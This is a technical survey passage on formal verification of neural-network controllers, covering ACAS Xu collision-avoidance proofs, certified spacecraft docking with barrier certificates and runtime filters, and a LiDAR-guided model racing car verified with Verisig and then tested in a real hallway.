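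Tools have improved a great deal since then, although the following work still concerns single decisions. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 186 queries: four properties on all 45 networks and six on one network each. Each query had a time limit of 116 seconds, whereas the original checks took from seconds to days and some never finished. The 2026 competition, run by Ladner and colleagues, still included the benchmark, and *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) uses it to test a new method.

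### Searching backwards from collisions

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022), Bak and Tran set out to prove that the whole system avoids collisions. Earlier closed-loop studies of the same networks, such as *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020), had covered only particular scenarios with small sets of starting states.

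Bak and Tran made assumptions that favour the system. The intruder flies straight at a constant speed, and the aircraft using the system also keeps a constant speed, has perfect sensors, and follows every advisory exactly and immediately. Real intruders manoeuvre and pilots hesitate, so a proof of safety under these assumptions would be only a first step. But a collision under them is strong evidence against the system, because chance or sensor error cannot explain it.

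The method rounds the networks' inputs. The first attempt rounded positions to 500 feet, speeds to 100 feet per second and headings to 1.5 degrees. The simulated aircraft still move precisely, because only the inputs are rounded. Jin and colleagues' boxes use the same idea, but this method applies it to existing networks and works for networks of any size.

The search then works backwards:

1. Take a small set of collision states, and assume a particular last advisory.
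2. Calculate all the states one second earlier from which that advisory leads into the set.
3. Divide those states into rounding cells. For each of the five advisories that could have come before, run the corresponding network on each cell, and keep the cells where it really outputs the advisory assumed in step 1.
4. If a cell lies more than 60,760 feet from the intruder, where the system is not yet active, the search has found a complete path from the start of an encounter to a collision. If no cells remain, this collision cannot happen. Otherwise, go back another second.

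Working backwards from collisions saves effort because they occupy a tiny part of the space. The collision zone, a circle with a radius of 500 feet, covers about one fifteen-thousandth of the area within the system's range.

Step 2 is also exact. While the aircraft turns at a fixed rate, its motion follows linear equations in its position and velocity, and a program can run these equations in reverse without error. The step therefore adds no impossible states to the sets, unlike the pendulum's box.

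The first attempt covered every possible collision. Only relative positions and headings matter, so Bak and Tran placed the intruder at the origin, flying east, and divided up everything else:

| Quantity | Range | Step | Pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own position | 1,000 by 1,000 feet | 500 feet | 4 |
| Own speed | 100 to 1,200 feet per second | 100 | 11 |
| Intruder's speed | 0 to 1,200 feet per second | 100 | 12 |
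| Own heading | 360 degrees | 1.5 degrees | 240 |
| Previous advisory | any of five | – | 5 |
| Vertical motion | same altitude throughout, or τ counting down | – | 2 |

Multiplying the pieces gives 4 × 11 × 12 × 240 × 5 × 2 = 1,267,200 starting partitions, and the program can search each one independently.

### Collisions within a minute

The search usually found a path to a collision in less than a minute. Such a path shows only that the rounded system fails, so Bak and Tran ran the original networks, without rounding, from a starting state taken from each path. These runs also ended in collisions. If they had not, the method would have halved one of the rounding steps and searched again. Bak and Tran proved that this process eventually either finds a collision in the original system or shows that the rounded system is safe.

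In one of the collisions, the aircraft flies at 140 feet per second and the intruder at 1,113. The system orders a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the aircraft is too slow to get out of the way. Bak and Tran suggest extending the range or adding an explicit "do not turn" advisory, because the "clear of conflict" advisory leaves the aircraft free to manoeuvre.

Another collision is more worrying because the system causes it. A fast intruder approaches from behind, and the aircraft is already moving away from its path. If both flew straight, they would pass more than 4,000 feet apart, based on the positions and speeds that Bak and Tran list. But the system orders a long right turn that brings the aircraft back into the intruder's path, and the two come within 254 feet of each other.

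In a third case, the intruder is unusually slow, flying at 390 feet per second, and the encounter lasts 159 seconds. Shortly before the collision, the advice switches from weak left to strong right, just as the intruder passes directly behind the aircraft and its direction jumps from −180 degrees to +180 degrees. Both numbers describe the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range, and nothing forces the network to treat them alike. Bak and Tran consider this jump the likely cause of the collision. It is a fault in how the designers encoded the input, and a check that stayed on one side of the jump would miss it.

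### A proof for the rounded system only

Many of the collisions involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran next limited the aircraft's own speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. They also used finer rounding, with steps of 250 feet and 50 feet per second. This gives 16 × 4 × 24 × 240 × 5 × 2 partitions, or about 3.7 million. The search took 32 minutes and showed that none of them can be reached from the start of an encounter.

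This proof covers only the rounded system. The original networks receive exact values, and for values between two rounded inputs they may produce a different advisory. For the guarantee to apply, an operator would have to fly with the rounding step installed, and rounding usually makes a controller perform slightly worse. A system with this step behaves like a large lookup table, which is what the networks were meant to replace.

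The proof also covers only speeds of about 680 to 820 miles per hour, faster than airliners normally fly. The analysis checks for a collision only once a second. Two aircraft closing at 2,400 feet per second cross the 1,000-foot danger zone in less than half a second, so a fast pass could fall between two checks. Bak and Tran say standard methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

The proof fails just below this speed range. With the aircraft flying at 964 feet per second, Bak and Tran found a collision in the original system during an encounter in which τ starts at 75 seconds. This case is less certain than the others because *Reluplex* lists 40 seconds among the nine values of τ, while Bak and Tran use 50 and switch networks at the times that 50 implies. If 40 is correct, their run used the wrong network for about ten seconds. That could change the result, since the aircraft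 finished only 1.5 feet inside the 500-foot limit. The same doubt affects the half of the 32-minute proof in which τ counts down, but not the collisions at the same altitude, where τ is always 0.

### How simulation compares

Engineers had evaluated the original networks in 1.5 million simulated encounters, with sensor noise and realistic manoeuvres, and estimated the chance of a near mid-air collision at about 1 in 10,000. Those simulations did not show whether the noise or the system caused the near collisions. The engineers also measured risk by comparing the number of near collisions with and without the system. A system can do well on that measure and still cause some collisions, as this one did when it turned the aircraft back into the intruder's path.

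Bak and Tran simulated 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters with both aircraft at the same altitude, and another 100 batches with τ counting down, all from random starting states and under their own favourable assumptions. At the same altitude, a batch had 17.07 collisions on average, or about one in 88,000 encounters. With τ counting down, the average was 0.07, or seven collisions in 150 million encounters. If collisions are independent of each other, about 93 per cent of batches with τ counting down would have none.

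The collisions at the same altitude mostly involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, with mean speeds of 133 and 998 feet per second. (One sentence in the paper has these the wrong way round.) Even 150 million runs of each kind missed the more extreme cases:

| | Random simulation | Backward search |
|---|---|---|
| Slowest intruder, same altitude | 927.6 ft/s | 390.1 ft/s |
| Fastest own speed, same altitude | 452.3 ft/s | 881.6 ft/s |
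| Fastest own speed, τ counting down | 343.0 ft/s | 964.1 ft/s |

One batch of simulations at the same altitude would almost certainly have shown that the system can fail. But someone who relied on it might have concluded that an aircraft flying faster than 500 feet per second was safe, which the backward search shows is false. The random starting states also make the simulations a poor guide to how often collisions would happen in real traffic, since real encounters are not spread evenly over all speeds and angles.

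### Proving the unrounded networks safe

Julian and Kochenderfer had already proved a closed-loop property of HorizontalCAS without rounding its distances or angles. They divided the space into 74.1 million cells and used a single-decision verifier to find which advisories each network could give anywhere in each cell. With 40 networks and five advisories, this took 14.8 billion queries and 227 hours of processor time. They then moved the cells forward in time, assuming that any advisory possible somewhere in a cell could be given at every point in it. This over-approximates the real system's behavior, so the proof holds for the actual networks.

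The set of reachable cells stopped changing 115 seconds after the aircraft reached the same altitude. Every further step would give the same set, so the proof has no time limit. It guarantees a separation of 1,046 feet.

Julian and Kochenderfer had to simplify the problem considerably to get this result. Their networks have less than half as many neurons as those of ACAS Xu. The aircraft flies at a fixed 200 feet per second and the intruder at a fixed 185. The intruder flies straight, and the aircraft turns at exactly the advised rate. When they allowed slightly different turn rates, the proof failed, although retrained networks that gave more warnings could tolerate deviations of 0.2 degrees per second. Allowing position errors of up to 5 per cent made the network checks take about a hundred times longer, and the system then failed verification. They also could not verify encounters at equal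 speeds, in part because the over-approximation let the intruder get closer than it really could.

Bak and Tran applied their own method to the larger ACAS Xu networks at the same two speeds. It proved the rounded system safe in 60.6 seconds, after checking 38,400 partitions. Their machine had 128 virtual processors, so the proof took about two hours of processor time, which is still about a hundred times less than the 227 hours for the smaller networks. Unlike the slower proof, however, it depends on the rounding step.

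### Closed-loop results since 2022

Nobody appears to have published a closed-loop proof for the 45 original networks since Bak and Tran's paper. The closest result is for VerticalCAS. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) criticise quantization for analysing "only a surrogate system" and verify the actual networks over an unlimited horizon.

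Teuber and colleagues start from an existing mathematical proof about aircraft motion, which defines a set of states from which the aircraft can still avoid a collision and a rule for which advisories keep it in that set. If a network follows the rule in every state in the set, the aircraft can never leave it. They therefore need to check only single decisions, because the earlier proof covers what happens over time. Unlike the third property in *Reluplex*, which came from intuition about what a sensible network would do, this rule comes from the physics of the encounter, so passing the check shows that the aircraft stay apart.

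Eight networks, one for each previous advisory except clear of conflict, were checked against intruders in level flight. Two were safe and six were not. Each check took between 17 minutes and five and a half hours. In one failure, the network switches from a climb advisory to a strong descent advisory, which leads to a near mid-air collision six seconds later.

Julian and Kochenderfer proved VerticalCAS safe against level intruders in 2019, but they used smaller networks and followed each encounter from its beginning. Teuber and colleagues start from any state in which a collision is still avoidable, including states the system might never reach by following its own advice. Their method is therefore stricter about starting states, but more lenient in that it leaves out clear-of-conflict advisories. Even the two safe networks might therefore give no alert when the aircraft needs to act.

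Christensen and colleagues instead correct the network's errors. They run the network at every point of the original table's grid and, wherever it is wrong, store the original table's answer in a small extra table. In flight, the system checks the extra table first and uses the network only if it finds nothing there. For their version of HorizontalCAS, the combined system takes up almost a thousand times less space than the full table. It is guaranteed to match the original table at every grid point, but not between grid points. It is also only as safe as the original table, and Teuber and colleagues report that earlier researchers had shown the original ACAS X proposal to be unsafe before any network was involved.

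## Spacecraft docking with safety certificates and runtime filters

Teuber and colleagues could verify an aircraft network one decision at a time because an earlier proof had already identified the states from which a collision was still avoidable. Most systems lack such a proof. Researchers can instead train a second neural network to find a suitable set of states, or leave the policy unproved and put a simple, verified component between it and the machine. They have tried both approaches on the same task, docking one spacecraft with another.

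### The docking task

Engineers call the moving craft the deputy and its target the chief. In the version that Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024) study in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, the deputy moves in a plane with the chief at its origin. The state has four numbers: the position (x, y) and the velocities vx and vy. The policy sets two thrusts, Fx and Fy, each of which can take any value from −1 to 1 newton. The deputy has a mass of 12 kilograms and moves according to the Clohessy–Wiltshire equations, a standard approximation for two craft in nearby orbits:

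- rate of change of vx = 2n·vy + 3n²·x + Fx/12
- rate of change of vy = −2n·vx + Fy/12

Here n is 0.001027 radians per second, or one orbit of the Earth about every 102 minutes. The terms containing n describe the orbital effects, which are weak at short range. Ten metres from the chief, 3n²·x is about 0.00003 metres per second squared, compared with 0.083 from full thrust.

The deputy has to reach a docking area one metre across without ever breaking a speed limit that tightens as it approaches:

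speed ≤ 0.2 + 2n·(distance to the chief)

The speed limit is 0.41 metres per second at 100 metres and 0.22 at 10 metres. A craft heading straight in at 0.2 metres per second has to decelerate at only about 0.0004 metres per second squared to stay within the limit, a two-hundredth of what its thrusters can do. The physics therefore allows many safe actions, and the difficulty is showing that the policy always picks one.

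Trained docking policies often break the speed limit. Mandal and colleagues trained networks of seven sizes and simulated each one 4,000 times from positions within 10 metres on each axis. A network with two layers of 32 neurons always docked but obeyed the speed limit in only 5 per cent of runs. With 64 neurons per layer, the network docked and obeyed the limit every time, and with 200 it obeyed the limit in 92 per cent of runs.

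### Why a fixed number of steps is not enough

Checking whole runs by copying the network once per step would take a lot of computation here. The policies that docked reliably took at least 50 steps on average, so a network with 40 neurons would become one with 2,000. Some runs take much longer than the average because the craft often spirals in, and a 50-step proof would not cover anything after step 50.

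*Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024) describes the same team's earlier attempt to prove progress instead. They wanted to show that from any state in a region, either the craft's distance or its speed falls within a few steps. Their first policy failed because it sometimes flew away from the chief for many steps before turning round. They retrained a smaller network with a reward for flying directly, divided the region into 71 pieces, and proved the property for all of them, using at most 12 steps. But this shows only that the craft eventually starts moving towards the chief, and it could still stop short or turn back. The team also tried dividing the states into a grid, but slow-moving states created loops in the resulting map, so they could not rule out the craft circling forever.

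### Barrier and Lyapunov certificates

A barrier certificate proves safety over an unlimited horizon by looking at one step at a time. It is a function B that gives every state s a number and meets three conditions, where s′ is the state one step after s under the policy:

- B(s) ≤ 0 for every starting state.
- B(s) > 0 for every unsafe state.
- If B(s) ≤ 0, then B(s′) ≤ 0.

Safety follows by induction. B is at most 0 at the start, and by the third condition, if B is at most 0 at one step, it is also at most 0 at the next. So B is at most 0 at every step. Since B is above 0 in every unsafe state, the system never enters one.

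As a made-up example, suppose a policy halves a craft's speed every second, while disturbances add at most 0.05 metres per second. The craft starts at 0.15 or less, and any speed above 0.2 is unsafe. Let B be the speed minus 0.15. From any speed up to 0.15, the next speed is at most 0.075 + 0.05 = 0.125, so B stays at or below 0 and the craft never reaches an unsafe speed.

A craft that never moves also satisfies a barrier certificate, so proving that it docks takes something else. A Lyapunov function V measures how far the system still has to go. In the form used for docking, V has a lowest possible value and falls by at least a fixed amount ε at every step until the system reaches its goal. It cannot go on falling for ever, so the system must get there. In the example, let V be the speed and let the goal be 0.11 or less. Above 0.11, the speed falls by at least 0.005 each second, so a craft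 starting at 0.15 needs at most 8 seconds. (It really needs no more than 3.)

Mandal and colleagues combine both ideas in one function, V, which is at most 1 on starting states and at least 1.00001 on unsafe ones. Whenever the craft is outside the goal and V is at most 1, V falls by at least 10⁻⁷ in the next step. V therefore never rises to an unsafe value, and the craft must eventually dock. The certificate doesn't set a useful deadline, because V may take up to ten million steps to fall by 1, which is nearly four months at one step per second.

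### Learning the certificate

Nobody has a formula for V that suits a given neural policy, so Mandal and colleagues train a second network to compute it. The training program samples states and adds a penalty wherever a condition fails. For the condition that V must fall, the penalty is:

max(0, V(s′) − V(s) + ε + a small margin)

When the total penalty reaches zero, every sampled state meets the conditions, but states in between may not. The verifier Marabou then searches the whole region for a state that violates a condition. If it finds a counterexample, the program adds points near it to the training data and trains again. The loop ends when Marabou proves that no counterexample exists, or after 12 hours.

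A timeout does not show that a policy is unsafe. *VeRecycle* (2025), which deals with similar certificates for systems with random behaviour, treats timeouts as inconclusive.

The policy has two layers of 20 neurons, and the certificate has two layers of 30. Checking that V decreases from s to s′ requires one copy of the policy and two of the certificate, one for each state. The check therefore involves 160 neurons, compared with 2,000 for a 50-step check, and its result holds for any number of steps.

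The loop retrains the policy along with the certificate, so the verified policy differs from the one that reinforcement learning produced. The penalties also leave out fuel use, which the original reward included, so a policy could pass verification and burn more fuel than before.

### From 2 metres to 11

Mandal and colleagues let the craft start at rest anywhere in a square around the chief, and made the square larger until the method failed. They ran each case five times. With a plain certificate, only one of 25 runs succeeded, on the smallest square, which extends 1 metre from the chief in each direction.

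Two changes helped. One was to set V by a simple rule inside the goal and in unsafe states, so the network only has to learn the values in between. With this change, all five runs succeeded for 2 metres and two succeeded for 3 metres, but none did for 4 or 5 metres.

The other change was to chain several policies together. One policy and its certificate cover the area close to the chief. The next policy starts further out and only has to bring the craft to a state that the first certificate covers, at which point a switch hands over control. The table shows the chains that reached each distance fastest:

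| Starting square extends | Policies | Fastest time | Mean time | Successful runs of last stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 1 | 1.2 h | 1.9 h | 5 of 5 |
| 3 m | 1 | 1.0 h | 1.8 h | 2 of 5 |
| 5 m | 2 | 1.8 h | 3.0 h | 5 of 5 |
| 7 m | 3 | 2.5 h | 2.8 h | 5 of 5 |
| 9 m | 4 | 3.6 h | 4.4 h | 5 of 5 |
| 11 m | 5 | 5.7 h | 7.7 h | 5 of 5 |

The times understate the work because each one counts only the fastest successful run for every earlier stage, and three of the five runs for the 3-metre stage timed out after 12 hours. Still, the chains clearly go further than a single certificate, and their later stages were much more reliable.

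The original benchmark starts the deputy up to 150 metres away. A square that extends 11 metres in each direction covers less than 1 per cent of the area within that distance. Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2025), in *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program*, describe the US Air Force research programme that worked with Mandal's team on this proof. They call the proof a state-of-the-art achievement, but say it also shows that current methods can handle only small sets of inputs and actions and fairly simple dynamics.

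### Certificates for simpler controllers

Dimensions have stayed low since then, as in the cersyve problems of the 2026 VNN-COMP competition. *Neural Backward Reach-Avoid Tubes with MPC Supervision for High-Dimensional Systems* (2026) trains networks to find safe sets for docking with more variables, but leaves verifying those networks to future work. It also assumes no disturbances and a target that does not tumble.

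Jain, Sanchez-Hurtado and colleagues (2026) get stronger guarantees in *Proof-Carrying Evolution* by giving up the neural policy. Their docking controller multiplies the four-number state by a fixed table of numbers, and its certificate is a quadratic function. A language model or a conventional search program proposes the numbers for both, and a checker tests them in milliseconds, using exact fractions to avoid rounding error. The best designs also have proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

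Their V shrinks by at least a fixed percentage each second, rather than by a tiny fixed amount, which gives a real deadline for docking. If V lost a fifth of its value every second, it would drop below a hundredth of its starting value in 21 seconds. In a typical run with one of the best language models, the certified docking time was 38 seconds, with the spacecraft ending within 2 centimetres of the target and moving at no more than 2 centimetres per second. However, the starting points were only 1.1 to 1.3 metres away, and this guarantee assumes unlimited thrust. For most of the best designs, Jain and colleagues also proved that V still falls when thrust is limited.

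The largest problem, in which a craft has to turn to a chosen orientation, has twelve variables. Nine are the entries of a rotation matrix, which describes an orientation with only three degrees of freedom, so the real dimension is six. A hand-tuned controller had the largest certified region, which covers every starting orientation up to 126.9 degrees from the target if the craft starts at rest.

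An experiment by Jain and colleagues shows the risk of training controllers first and verifying them later. A search that ignored certificates produced 9,399 docking controllers, and when they looked for certificates afterwards, they found them for only two. A different kind of certificate might have covered more, but searches that kept certified designs as they went found new certified designs in every run.

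### Checking each action instead

A runtime filter, also known as a shield or run time assurance, checks each action before the machine carries it out and replaces any that could lead to danger. This means nothing has to be proved about the policy.

Suppose a craft is moving straight towards an obstacle and has to stop before reaching it. With speed v and braking deceleration a, its stopping distance is v²/(2a). One newton of thrust on a 12-kilogram craft gives a = 1/12 m/s², so the stopping distance is 6v² metres. The filter allows an action only if, one second later, the stopping distance will be no longer than the remaining gap. Otherwise it brakes at full thrust.

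Let the gap be 0.5 metres and the speed 0.2 metres per second:

1. The policy proposes full thrust forward. After one second the speed would be 0.283 and the gap 0.258, but stopping would take 0.482 metres. The filter would reject this.
2. The policy proposes coasting instead. The gap would shrink to 0.3 metres, and stopping would take 0.24. The filter allows it.
3. The policy proposes coasting again. The gap would be 0.1 metres, which is too short, so the filter brakes. The speed drops to 0.117 and the gap to 0.142, while stopping now takes 0.082 metres.

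Braking always works here because every centimetre travelled at full braking shortens both the gap and the stopping distance by a centimetre. The margin was 0.06 metres before the filter stepped in, and it was still 0.06 metres a second later. In other words, the stopping distance minus the gap is a barrier certificate for the filtered craft. It starts at or below 0, any allowed action keeps it there, and so does braking. The proof is the same whether the policy has 40 neurons or 40 billion. (It ignores the weak orbital forces.)

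The filter has to look ahead, because if it waited until the craft was dangerously close, there might be no action that could prevent a collision. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap et al., 2022) compares two ways of doing this. An explicit filter uses a formula for the safe states, as in the braking example. An implicit filter simulates the fallback controller from the next state and checks that the craft stays safe. Explicit filters are usually faster, but it can be hard to find a formula that doesn't exclude too many safe states.

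Filters also differ in how they intervene. A switching filter hands control to the fallback, while an optimizing filter makes the smallest change that keeps the action safe. Hobbs and colleagues combine the two because some rules, such as a limit on total fuel, don't fit an optimizing filter. Their filter covers 14 constraints. The craft must avoid collisions, slow down on approach, keep sensitive sensors from pointing at the Sun, and avoid overheating or running down its battery. If its thrusters fail, it must drift without hitting the chief.

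### Docking agents trained with filters

Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 agents, with ten random seeds for each setup, to find out what filters do to learning. The docking agents started 100 to 150 metres from the chief and had to come within 20 metres at less than 0.2 metres per second. The table gives averages for the two-dimensional task with an explicit switching filter and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common training algorithm:

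| Training | Docked, filter on | Docked, filter off | Unsafe steps per run, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 60% | 47% | 132 of 261 |
| No filter, penalty for unsafe speed | 67% | 68% | 1.1 of 759 |
| Filter, no penalty | 85% | 83% | 155 of 230 |
| Filter, penalty for each intervention | 88% | 89% | 1.2 of 703 |
| Filter, agent learns from the corrected action | 0% | 0% | 18 of 18 |

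Agents trained with a filter and no penalty docked almost as well when the filter was removed, but they broke the speed rules in two thirds of their steps. They had never needed to learn the rules, because the filter enforced them. Adding a small penalty during training for each filter intervention almost eliminated these violations. Training without a filter but with a penalty for unsafe speed did so too.

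Some docking agents also became dependent on an implicit switching filter. Agents trained without a penalty docked in 92 per cent of runs with the filter on and 34 per cent with it off. The penalty helped less here, as agents trained with it docked in 73 per cent of runs with the filter on and 46 per cent with it off. The random seed partly determined whether a particular agent became dependent.

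An agent's dependence on the filter does no harm as long as the filter is always on and works correctly, but not every design guarantees this. In the prototype control panel that Hobbs and colleagues describe, a human operator can change the limits, rank the constraints and switch individual ones off. An agent that relies on the filter could become dangerous as soon as an operator made such a change.

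The agents in the last row of the table never docked, even with the filter on. Filters are also limited in that they cannot make a bad policy complete its task, even if they keep it safe.

Hamilton and colleagues got poor docking results with Soft Actor-Critic, another training algorithm, in every setup they tried. They suspect this was partly because the benchmark's designers had chosen the rewards with PPO in mind.

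### Whether the burden only moves

Marzari and colleagues argue that methods like these "shift rather than eliminate the verification burden". A learned certificate is itself a neural network that someone has to verify, and both certificates and filters need a correct model of the environment.

The braking example shows how much can depend on the model's accuracy. Suppose a fault halves the thrust. The real stopping distance is now 12v², but the filter still calculates 6v². It would let the craft get to 0.3 metres from the obstacle at 0.2 metres per second, when stopping takes 0.48 metres. The craft would pass every check and still hit the obstacle at about 0.12 metres per second.

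Smaller modelling choices can affect results too. Jain and colleagues also certified controllers that chase a manoeuvring target, and their ranking of the best designs changed when they replaced a simple step-by-step approximation of the motion with a more accurate one.

A designer can allow for some of this by assuming worst-case conditions. A filter that always calculated with half thrust would have prevented the collision but slowed the approach. Jain and colleagues' proofs for the chase cover every manoeuvre by a target whose thrust stays within a stated limit. But someone has to choose that limit, and the proofs don't cover a target that exceeds it.

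A filter also needs a fallback that is safe to start from any state the filter allows. Spacecraft have a good one in some situations. Hobbs and colleagues describe elliptical paths on which the deputy can circle the chief without using fuel or colliding with it. On a road, stopping may be dangerous. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) describes a self-driving car whose safety system slowed it down when it strayed from its planned path. Another component limited how fast the car could steer at low speed, so slowing down made it harder to get back on the path, and the car could end up stuttering in the middle of an intersection.

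The best reply to the objection is that verifying the filter is easier than verifying the policy. Proving the braking filter safe takes a few lines of algebra, whereas Mandal and colleagues needed hours to prove a 40-neuron policy safe and had to retrain it to do so.

*Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma and colleagues, 2020) uses this difference to keep an agent safe even while it learns. Its system, REVEL, pairs a neural policy with a simple fallback made of linear rules, and proves that the fallback never leaves a certain set of states. The agent may take the network's action only if every possible next state lies in that set. Otherwise the fallback acts. As the network improves, REVEL trains a better fallback to imitate it and proves that one safe too, but it never has to verify the network. It needs a hand-built safe fallback to start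 from, and worst-case bounds on how the environment behaves.

Marzari and colleagues also say that researchers have demonstrated shields mainly in small problems with discrete states and actions, although REVEL and the docking filters both work with continuous ones.

The reply works well for safety but does not show that the craft will arrive. Guaranteeing that it will dock requires a proof about the controller that flies it there. So far, such proofs have covered either a small network flying the craft close to the target or, in Jain and colleagues' work, a controller with no neural network.

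## A racing car that steers by LiDAR

The docking policies received their exact position and velocity. Most robots must estimate these from sensors, so a closed-loop proof also needs an observation model, which describes what the sensors would report in each state. In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020) built such a model for a racing car one tenth the size of a real one. They proved that most of their trained controllers would keep clear of the walls, then drove the car down a real hallway. One verified controller crashed in all ten of its runs.

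### The car and its controllers

The car drives round a square of hallways joined by right-hand turns. Its only sensor is a LiDAR, which sends out laser rays in many directions and measures how far each one travels before it hits something. The throttle is fixed, and ten times a second a neural network uses the latest readings to choose a steering angle δ between −15 and 15 degrees.

Four numbers describe the car's state: its position (x, y), its speed v and its heading θ. With the measured values for this car filled in, the equations of motion are:

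- rate of change of x = v·cos θ
- rate of change of y = v·sin θ
- rate of change of v = 1.633·(2.4 − v)
- rate of change of θ = (v/0.45)·tan δ

The speed therefore climbs towards 2.4 metres per second. At that speed, full steering turns the car through 90 degrees in about 1.1 seconds. A more detailed model includes the slip angle, the angle between the direction the car points and the direction it moves. Ivanov and colleagues set it to zero because its formula contains an inverse tangent, which most verification tools for hybrid systems don't support. They saw no significant loss of accuracy at these low speeds.

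The researchers trained 12 controllers that use 21 LiDAR rays, six with an algorithm called deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) and six with a later variant called TD3. Both algorithms also train a critic, a network that estimates the return from each action. TD3 uses two critics, which makes training more stable. A controller earned 10 points for each step without a crash and lost 100 for a crash. On the straights, it also received a penalty that grew with the square of the steering angle, partly because smoother steering is easier to verify.

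### Which wall each ray hits

A full scan has 1,081 rays, a quarter of a degree apart. If a ray leaves the car at an angle α from its heading, its direction relative to the hallway is φ = θ + α, where 0 is straight ahead and −90 degrees is directly to the right. In a right-hand corner, the rays can reach four walls, and the reading depends on which one a ray hits:

| Direction of the ray | Wall | Reading |
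|---|---|---|
| φ up to θr | right wall of the current hallway | dr / cos(90° + φ) |
| φ from θr to −90° | near wall of the next hallway | db / cos(180° + φ) |
| φ from −90° to θl | far wall of the next hallway | dt / cos φ |
| φ above θl | left wall of the current hallway | dl / cos(90° − φ) |

Here dr, db, dt and dl are the car's distances to the four walls, and θr and θl are the directions of the inner and outer corners. If no wall is within 5 metres, the reading is 5.

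The formula for a ray changes as the car moves and turns, so the observation model is a hybrid system even though the car's motion is smooth. When another researcher asked for a simpler continuous version, Ivanov replied in *2020 Benchmark Proposal* that the LiDAR model "will always be hybrid by definition". In *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems* (2018), Sun, Khedr and Shoukry had already verified a robot guided by LiDAR, but its sensor always faced the same way. The wall each ray hit therefore depended only on the robot's position, so they could divide the floor into regions in advance.

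### Long rays and doubtful rays

Because of the cosines in these formulas, a small uncertainty in the car's heading causes a large uncertainty in the reading of any ray that runs almost parallel to a wall. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025), which uses the same car in simulation, gives the hallway's width as 1.5 metres, so a car in the middle is 0.75 metres from each wall. If its heading is uncertain by 1 degree either way, the reading of a ray that meets the wall at right angles changes by only a tenth of a millimetre. A ray that meets the wall at 10 degrees should read 4.32 metres, but could read anything from 3.93 to 4.79. The network receives both readings, so its steering can become very uncertain too.

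Rays near a corner cause a different problem. The verifier tracks a set of possible states, and a ray may hit one wall from some of them and another wall from the rest, so the verifier has to follow both cases. Three such rays can produce eight cases, and each case can split again at the next decision, a tenth of a second later.

The number of doubtful rays grows with the total number of rays. The experiments used 21 rays covering 230 degrees, so the rays were 11.5 degrees apart. If the heading is uncertain by 2 degrees in total, a given corner usually has no doubtful ray. A full scan would have about eight at each corner, which allows up to 256 combinations. Some of these cannot occur, because rays cross a corner in order as the car turns, but Ivanov and colleagues still found that the work of verification grows exponentially with the number of rays.

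### What the verifier proved

The property was that the car, starting anywhere in a 20-centimetre strip in the middle of the hallway, does not come within 0.3 metres of a wall during the first 7 seconds. The car makes 70 decisions in that time, which is enough to take the first turn and get about halfway down the next hallway.

Ivanov and colleagues used their own tool, Verisig, because they could not encode the LiDAR model in any other. Verisig encloses the reachable set in Taylor models, which are polynomials with an error range added. Like zonotopes, Taylor models preserve the dependencies between quantities, but they can also represent curved shapes. To limit the error, the team cut the starting strip into pieces 0.5 centimetres wide, and tried 0.2 and then 0.1 centimetres if the proof failed.

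| Rays | Training | Neurons in each of two layers | Controllers verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | DDPG | 64 | 2 of 3 |
| 21 | DDPG | 128 | 2 of 3 |
| 21 | TD3 | 64 | 3 of 3 |
| 21 | TD3 | 128 | 3 of 3 |
| 41 | TD3 | 64 | 1 of 1, apart from 2 of its 100 pieces |
| 41 | TD3 | 128 | 0 of 1 |
| 61 | TD3 | 64 and 128 | 0 of 2 |

Verisig could handle at most 41 rays, and even then the team stopped two pieces of the proof after 24 hours, leaving small gaps. The longest 21-ray proof, for DDPG 128 × 128 number 1, had 100 pieces that took an average of 4.7 hours each, or about 465 hours of processor time in total.

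Ivanov and colleagues report that the network accounted for roughly 10 per cent of the verification time, and the car and its surroundings took up the rest. In their table, the share is 8 to 12 per cent for the smaller networks with 21 rays, 17 to 20 per cent for the larger ones, and only 5 per cent in the setup with the most rays, 41. A faster method for checking neural networks would therefore have saved little time.

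### Twelve controllers in a real hallway

The team then drove the car in a hallway with the same dimensions as the model. Each of the twelve 21-ray controllers made ten 7-second runs with most of the reflective surfaces covered, and ten more in the unmodified hallway. A run counted as safe if the car did not hit a wall, a much looser standard than staying 0.3 metres away.

| Controller | Verified | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, unmodified |
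|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG 64 × 64, number 1 | yes | 9 | 0 |
| DDPG 64 × 64, number 2 | yes | 9 | 2 |
| DDPG 64 × 64, number 3 | no | 10 | 8 |
| DDPG 128 × 128, number 1 | yes | 10 | 8 |
| DDPG 128 × 128, number 2 | yes | 7 | 4 |
| DDPG 128 × 128, number 3 | no | 9 | 0 |
| TD3 64 × 64, number 1 | yes | 8 | 9 |
| TD3 64 × 64, number 2 | yes | 10 | 9 |
| TD3 64 × 64, number 3 | yes | 10 | 9 |
| TD3 128 × 128, number 1 | yes | 9 | 9 |
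| TD3 128 × 128, number 2 | yes | 9 | 5 |
| TD3 128 × 128, number 3 | yes | 9 | 9 |

The paper gives no totals, but its rows add up to 109 safe runs out of 120 with the surfaces covered and 72 out of 120 in the unmodified hallway. The DDPG controllers account for most of the drop. They were safe in 22 of 60 runs in the unmodified hallway, compared with 50 of 60 for the TD3 controllers.

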